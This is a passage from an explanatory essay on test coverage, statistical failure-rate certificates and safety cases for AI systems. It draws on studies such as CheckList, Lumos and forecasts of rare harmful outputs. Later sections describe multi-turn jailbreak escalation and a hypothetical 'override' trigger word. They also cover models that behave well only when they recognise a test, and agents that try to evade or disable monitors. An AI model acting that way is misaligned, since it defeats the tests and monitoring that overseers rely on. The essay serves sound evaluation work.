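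These models are small and old compared with current chatbots, and the changes were mostly typos and substituted words. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work. In that kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.

### Counting kinds of input and behaviour

Other scores are meant to describe the cases themselves. One approach in the survey trains a second network to summarise each picture in a few numbers, divides each number's range into sections, and counts the combinations of sections that the tests reach. A program can check this kind of coverage exactly. But the second network learns to summarise from the training pictures, so this score may also leave out the snow-covered stop sign.

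People can also write the categories. In CheckList (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed a grid for testing language software. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, and each column is a type of test. For a program that detects whether a message contains a supervisor's approval, the row for negation might contain:

- a simple test with a known answer ("I do not approve this" is not an approval)
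- a test in which the answer should stay the same (changing the customer's name in that message)
- a test in which the answer should move in a known direction (adding "not" to an approval should make the program less confident that it is one)

In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. That is good evidence that the grid helps people think of tests, though it doesn't show that a full grid covers every kind of failure. A program can confirm that no cell is empty, but somebody has to think of the rows, and one test is enough to fill a cell.

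### Counting written requirements

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, count the requirements in a prompt. Their method is for testing a program that a language model wrote, not for testing the model. In their main example, the prompt asks for a function that takes two whole numbers, n and m, and has three requirements:

- Find the average of the whole numbers from n to m.
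- Round it to the nearest whole number and convert it to binary.
- Return −1 if n is greater than m.

Suppose the model's program leaves out the third requirement. Tests with the numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 13 execute every line and pass. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 exposes the fault but executes no new lines, so a tester aiming only for full statement coverage has no reason to write it.

To find out which requirements a test covers, a language model reads the prompt and the test and gives a probability p that the test follows from the prompt. Its *surprise* is −log p. The method then increases the model's attention to the words of one requirement and calculates the surprise again. The test covers that requirement if

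(surprise with extra attention to the requirement) − (original surprise) < τ,

where τ is zero or a negative number. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for instance, the surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a change of −0.47. Changing the attention also adds noise, so Tambon and colleagues tuned τ on a small set of examples. The final score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

On two sets of programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma3 as the scoring models, test suites with higher coverage scores were more likely to find a fault, even among suites of the same size. For suites of three tests, going from 0% to 100% coverage raised the chance of finding a fault by 39 percentage points with Qwen and 15 with Gemma on the easier set, and by 7 and 9 points on the harder one. The increase was smaller for larger suites.

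A second experiment used 156 faulty programs that had passed an initial set of tests. A model wrote two more groups of tests, one from the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked and the other from the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

| Problems | Guidance | Tests reached the fault | Tests detected the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set (88 programs) | Unexecuted lines | 54 | 16 |
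| Easier set (88 programs) | Uncovered requirements | 81 | 43 |
| Harder set (68 programs) | Unexecuted lines | 35 | 16 |
| Harder set (68 programs) | Uncovered requirements | 52 | 39 |

A test reached the fault if the faulty and correct programs behaved differently on it. To detect the fault, the test also had to expect the right answer. On the easier set, tests written from the code reached 54 faults but detected only 16, which suggests that the model often specified the wrong expected answer. Part of the second group's advantage may therefore come from more accurate expected answers. Adding a group given the requirements without any marks would have shown how much the coverage score contributed.

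The score can also be too high. In the example, Qwen counted the rounding requirement as covered by the tests on 1 to 5 and 7 to 13, but the averages are 3 and 10, so neither needs rounding. The average of consecutive whole numbers is always either whole or halfway between two whole numbers, so rounding matters only for the halfway cases, and the prompt doesn't specify whether to round them up or down. All three requirements can count as covered without anyone noticing this gap.

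A program could recompute the probabilities and confirm that the surprise fell by more than τ. That would show that the test counts as relevant under the scoring model, but a different model might classify the same test differently.

### Counting situations in a model of the world

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that neuron coverage is weak evidence about the safety of a whole machine, such as a self-driving car or drone. They suggest measuring coverage of a *symbolic world model*, an explicit description of the entities around the machine, their relations and how these change.

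A very simple model of the situations a car may face might have three kinds of road user (pedestrian, cyclist and driver), three positions (beside the road, at its edge and on it) and two light conditions (day and night). That makes 18 situations. A solver can rule out any that the model's constraints forbid and check that the tests include all the others. To cover transitions, the tests must also include changes between situations, such as a pedestrian stepping from the edge onto the road. Otherwise, a suite could include a pedestrian in every position and never test whether the car brakes when one steps out.

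Zheng and colleagues also want tests to cover known hazards and conditions close to the limits of safe operation. They describe two tools that could supply such cases. TARGET turns traffic rules into simulated driving scenarios, and SAFE does the same with accident reports and sketches. A test suite based on accident reports has some connection to real failures, but only to kinds that have already happened.

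Zheng and colleagues propose world-model coverage as a research direction, so its link to failures is still untested. Dickson's point that proofs are about symbols also applies here. A neural network has to turn camera images into those symbols, and if it mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, a test may count towards the wrong situation. Someone pushing a bicycle across the road may not fit any of the three kinds of road user. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the world model and advise against treating it as ground truth.

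### What would connect a score to failures?

Given precise definitions, a solver or a simple program can confirm the count behind a coverage score, find an item that the tests missed, or prove that no input could reach that item. But a proof of 100% coverage shows only that the tests meet the criterion. To conclude anything about untested cases, an engineer also needs a proof that the system behaves uniformly on the cases belonging to each item. The two-neuron network shows how easily this uniformity can fail.

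Without such a proof, researchers have to test the connection by experiment. They could take systems with known failures, preferably failures that users encountered, and build many test suites of equal size but different scores. The score would be useful evidence if higher-scoring suites found more of the failures, including on systems not used to tune the coverage criterion. The comparison should include randomly chosen suites with the same computing time.

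A developer can also check a coverage criterion on their own system by running more tests on items the suite already covers. Suppose the bank's assistant passes its one test on negated approvals, and the developer then tries 20 new messages of the same kind. If the assistant misreads "I can't say I approve", the first test didn't show that it handles that cell of the grid, and the developer has reason to doubt the other cells that contain only one test.

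## What can be claimed when a proof is out of reach?

A developer who can't prove that a system behaves uniformly can still learn about untried inputs by choosing the tests at random. Suppose the bank draws 3,000 messages at random from those its customers send, runs the assistant on each and finds no mistakes. The bank can then put a limit on how often the assistant fails, without sorting the messages into classes or knowing how the assistant works. This result is weaker than a proof because it doesn't guarantee that the assistant never fails. Such a limit is a *statistical certificate* if it holds with a stated confidence for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

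### What 3,000 passes show

If the assistant fails on a share p of all messages, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. So if all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

For the bank, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 straight passes would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests don't show that. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion uses would produce about a million failures.

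A certificate can be correct even when testing misses a serious flaw. If one message in 10,000 contains the word "override", which makes the assistant release the balance, a random sample of 3,000 messages has a 74% chance of including no such message. The 0.1% bound on the failure rate still holds, because the flaw affects only 0.01% of messages.

The rule of three also requires a perfect score. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for a trial that tolerates some failures:

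n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate the developer expects, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the risk of each wrong verdict that the developer will accept. For a 5% risk each of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645. With p₀ = 0.1% and p = 0.05%, the bank needs about 31,500 tests and should expect about 16 to fail.

### One failure in a billion

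Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test per second. A thousand copies of the assistant could finish in five weeks, but something would have to judge 3 billion responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in a million would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and a single real failure among the flagged responses would raise the number of tests needed to about 4.7 billion.

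NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the same problem for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual target for critical flight software is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, 10,000 computers would have to run day and night for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

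Combining less reliable parts could reach the target if their failures were independent. Three programs that each fail on one case in 1,000 would then all fail together on one case in a billion. Butler and Finelli argued that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases, and that establishing independence at this level takes about as much testing as establishing the reliability of the combination. Their objection applies equally to a bank that uses one language model to check another, since models trained on similar texts may misread the same message.

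Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how far testing should change what an engineer already believes. Take an engineer who starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that the next m tests also pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 passes, the chance of passing another 3,000 tests is about a half, and the chance of passing a billion more is about 3 in a million. To be confident about a billion uses after the tests, the engineer would need some other reason to be nearly that confident before them. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including proofs and experience with similar systems, and thought them useful but too weak to justify claims of one failure in a billion hours.

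### Kinds of behaviour nobody has seen

A failure rate counts only failures the oracle can detect, but developers also worry about behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random transcripts and sort them by the kind of behaviour they show. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the next transcript shows a new kind with probability about 40/1,000, or 4%. The reason is that exactly 40 of the 1,000 transcripts show a kind that appears in none of the other 999, so if the same transcripts arrived in random order, the last one would show a new kind 4% of the time.

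Among the next 10,000 conversations, the bank should then expect about 400 that show kinds missing from its sample. The bank can't tell from this estimate how many new kinds there are or whether any are harmful. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the conversations. If they group all refusals into one kind, fewer kinds appear only once and the estimate falls, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

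If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is 0, but this does not prove that no new kind can appear. The bank can get a firmer bound by fixing its list of kinds after the first 1,000 transcripts and then drawing 3,000 more. If all 3,000 fit the list, the rule of three puts the probability of a new kind below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

### Writing the distribution down

The bank can sample from real messages, but a developer testing a system before release has to decide what to sample from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program describes a random procedure for generating prompts, and the certificate applies to the resulting distribution.

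One of their programs tests whether a model stays safe over a conversation. It starts from a graph of harmful questions, in which lines join questions with closely related meanings. The program picks a question at random, then one of its neighbours, then an unused neighbour of that one, and puts all three to the model in a single conversation. The run succeeds only if a judge rates every reply safe. Another version chooses each new question based on the model's last reply, moving further from the attacker's goal after a refusal and closer after a compliant reply.

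After n runs with k successes, Lumos can calculate a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate. The lower bound is the success rate at which the probability of k or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper bound is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. If every run succeeds, the interval's upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.7/n. This is slightly looser than the rule of three, which gives 3/n, because the interval splits the 5% risk of error between two bounds.

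The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. Lumos starts each run from the same state, and Chaudhary and colleagues require outside tools, including the judge, to keep no memory between runs. A developer who tests a commercial model over the internet may not know whether the provider updates it during testing.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test how well two small models answer questions about pictures of simulated driving scenes. The table gives 95% bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

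| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

(They give the sample size as 200, but also report an accuracy of 83.2%, which isn't a possible share of 200. It would fit 208 correct answers out of 250.)

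Qwen2-VL's mistakes about right turns in the rain were more a nuisance than a danger, although the paper describes its answers as unsafe. The road in those scenes was always clear, so the model advised against a turn that the car could have made. Llava's mistakes about stopping are more worrying, because in one scene it reported a clear road when a barrier was straight ahead. Even for stopping, the score depends on the share of scenes in which the programmer places a barrier. A model that always answered "no" would be right in exactly the scenes that had no barrier, so changing that share would change its certified accuracy.

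Lumos can also average BEAVER's proven bounds for single prompts over a random sample of prompts and add a margin for sampling error. In ten tests with prompts designed to extract an email address, the averaged bounds put the chance of Qwen3-4B revealing private information at 24% or more. When the researchers instead took one reply to each prompt with the model's default settings, the bounds put that chance at 1–6%. They attribute the gap to those settings, which affect how the model chooses tokens.

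### Failures too rare for the sample

Most safety tests take only one or a few replies to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each, without any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

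With so many replies, the judge's mistakes begin to matter. If the judge, an AI classifier, wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged its harmless replies much less often than that, but the exact percentages still call for some caution.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the real model and 0.1 in the unsafe one. Among 500 replies from the unsafe model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's probability.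 Five hundred replies from the real model would probably have included no harmful ones.

In their experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and its estimates can be wrong if the real model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. They also found that harmlessly rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use for predicting the risk of another.

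Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A larger deployment includes more unusual prompts, so its worst prompt tends to have a higher elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a pattern: if p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

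log(−log p) falls in a straight line as log n rises.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and to 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 1 in 60. The developer can forecast this before any test has produced a bad reply. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

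The method was tested mainly on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When forecasts used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes responses that give the same information in different words.

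A factor of ten is good enough for some decisions, such as whether to delay a release for more work. But no theorem guarantees that a model's failures will keep following the line, and the largest deployment in the study was only 1,000 times the size of its test set. The method also works only if the rare failures are more extreme versions of weaknesses found in the sample. If a model misbehaves only on one secret phrase, testers can't predict this from the elicitation probabilities of other prompts.

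### How often each case occurs

A random sample is informative because common cases appear in it more often than rare ones. Testers who choose the cases themselves can easily lose this property. Wiesbrock imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer in Germany who wants 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94%. Another tester, who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures, measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would have found this if they had weighted their results by that ratio.

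For a driverless train, the equivalent of "cats and dogs in Germany" is the *operational design domain*, the written description of the conditions the system is meant to operate in. Engineers often write it as a structured list of weather, track types, signals and people, which divides all situations into classes. Wiesbrock adds the probability of each class. A full table of these probabilities would be too large to maintain, so engineers specify how often each feature occurs on its own and describe the main dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians when it rains. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

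The tester draws classes at random from this model and turns each into a real or simulated scene. To make the results representative, Wiesbrock asks engineers to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. This is a weaker form of uniformity, since a class may still contain both passes and failures. He concedes that engineers can hardly achieve even this systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

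Wiesbrock rejects covering arrays because their results don't reflect how often each case occurs. That's a fair objection to using them to estimate accuracy, but testers mostly use them to find faults, and a deliberately unrepresentative suite may be better for that.

An average can also hide poor performance for one group. In another of his examples, a train's detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet has an acceptable average. The developer needs a separate certificate for each group. By the rule of three, a bank that wants a 0.1% bound for both English and Spanish speakers needs 3,000 passes in each language.

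### When use differs from testing

Every certificate above assumes that the tests resemble actual use. If they differ, but no message is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. For example, if the bank launches a new product that makes some messages up to 20 times as common, a bound of 0.1% becomes 2%. If use includes messages that could never have appeared in testing, no such c exists, and the certificate provides no information about those messages.

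Attackers break the assumption on purpose. Once an attacker discovers that "override" works, they may send only that message, even if it was one in 10,000 before. They can also repeat a request. If a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001, asking 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of getting it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt. The adaptive program in Lumos changes its questions in response to the model, but only by a rule its programmer wrote. The bank needs a proof about all inputs, like the one for its £500 payment limit, to protect against someone who can choose any input.

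Attackers may also need several turns to succeed. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model might respond well at first but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

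An AI system may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have measured it by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Leading models have done clearly better than chance, though they make mistakes. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

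A larger sample doesn't help if an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because 3 billion passes would show only that it behaves well in tests it recognises. Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations, and can keep sampling after release. A proof that covers every input avoids the problem, because a model can recognise a test only from something in its input.

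### Putting the evidence into one argument

The bank may end up with a proof about its payment checker, a complete test suite for another small program and a statistical certificate for its language model. It needs a way to combine them, such as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

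The author of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Part of the bank's might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No more than £500 a day leaves any account | Proof about the payment checker | The model can't reach the payment system by another route |
| The program that releases balances follows the bank's rule after any sequence of commands | Complete test suite | The program has at most eight states |
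| The model proposes a wrong payment for at most 0.1% of requests | 3,000 random requests without a failure | Requests, and the model's behaviour, are the same in use as in the tests |

The certificate and the proof can together support a claim that neither supports alone. With a million payment requests a day, the certificate limits the expected number of wrong payments to about 1,000 a day, and the proof limits each one to £500, so the expected loss is at most about £500,000 a day. The certificate alone would not rule out a single wrong payment that empties an account, and the proof would still hold if every payment were wrong.

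The argument also depends on every assumption in the last column. The chances of error in the statistical claims add up, so if two certificates each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90%.

Guidance documents on safety cases call for different evidence of coverage. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for developers to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Complete data cover stated features of the operating environment, such as lighting or weather. Developers also need verification data that the model's builders never see, and they can use formal verification alongside tests. These provisions together come close to case coverage combined with a representative sample, whereas DO-333 in aviation calls for a check that the requirements are complete.

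ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, still a draft in 2025, covers the verification and validation of AI systems by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. It gives guidance on methods, so a developer who follows it still has to argue that a particular set of tests was sufficient.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could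 advance to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Much of the September guidelines concerns containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models train) to find gaps. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which the results would block further progress. Containment and monitoring are sensible responses to the assumptions above, but a failed attempt to break out of a sandbox doesn't show that other attempts would fail. Because the attackers didn't choose their methods at random, the results also can't by themselves support a statistical estimate of how often other attacks would succeed.

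The guidelines also call for live monitoring with high *recall*, the share of misaligned actions that the monitor catches. Recall is a kind of coverage score, and it is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the actions the monitor missed. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitors. Those tests can give a reliable miss rate for similar incidents, but an agent may find a method the tests didn't include.
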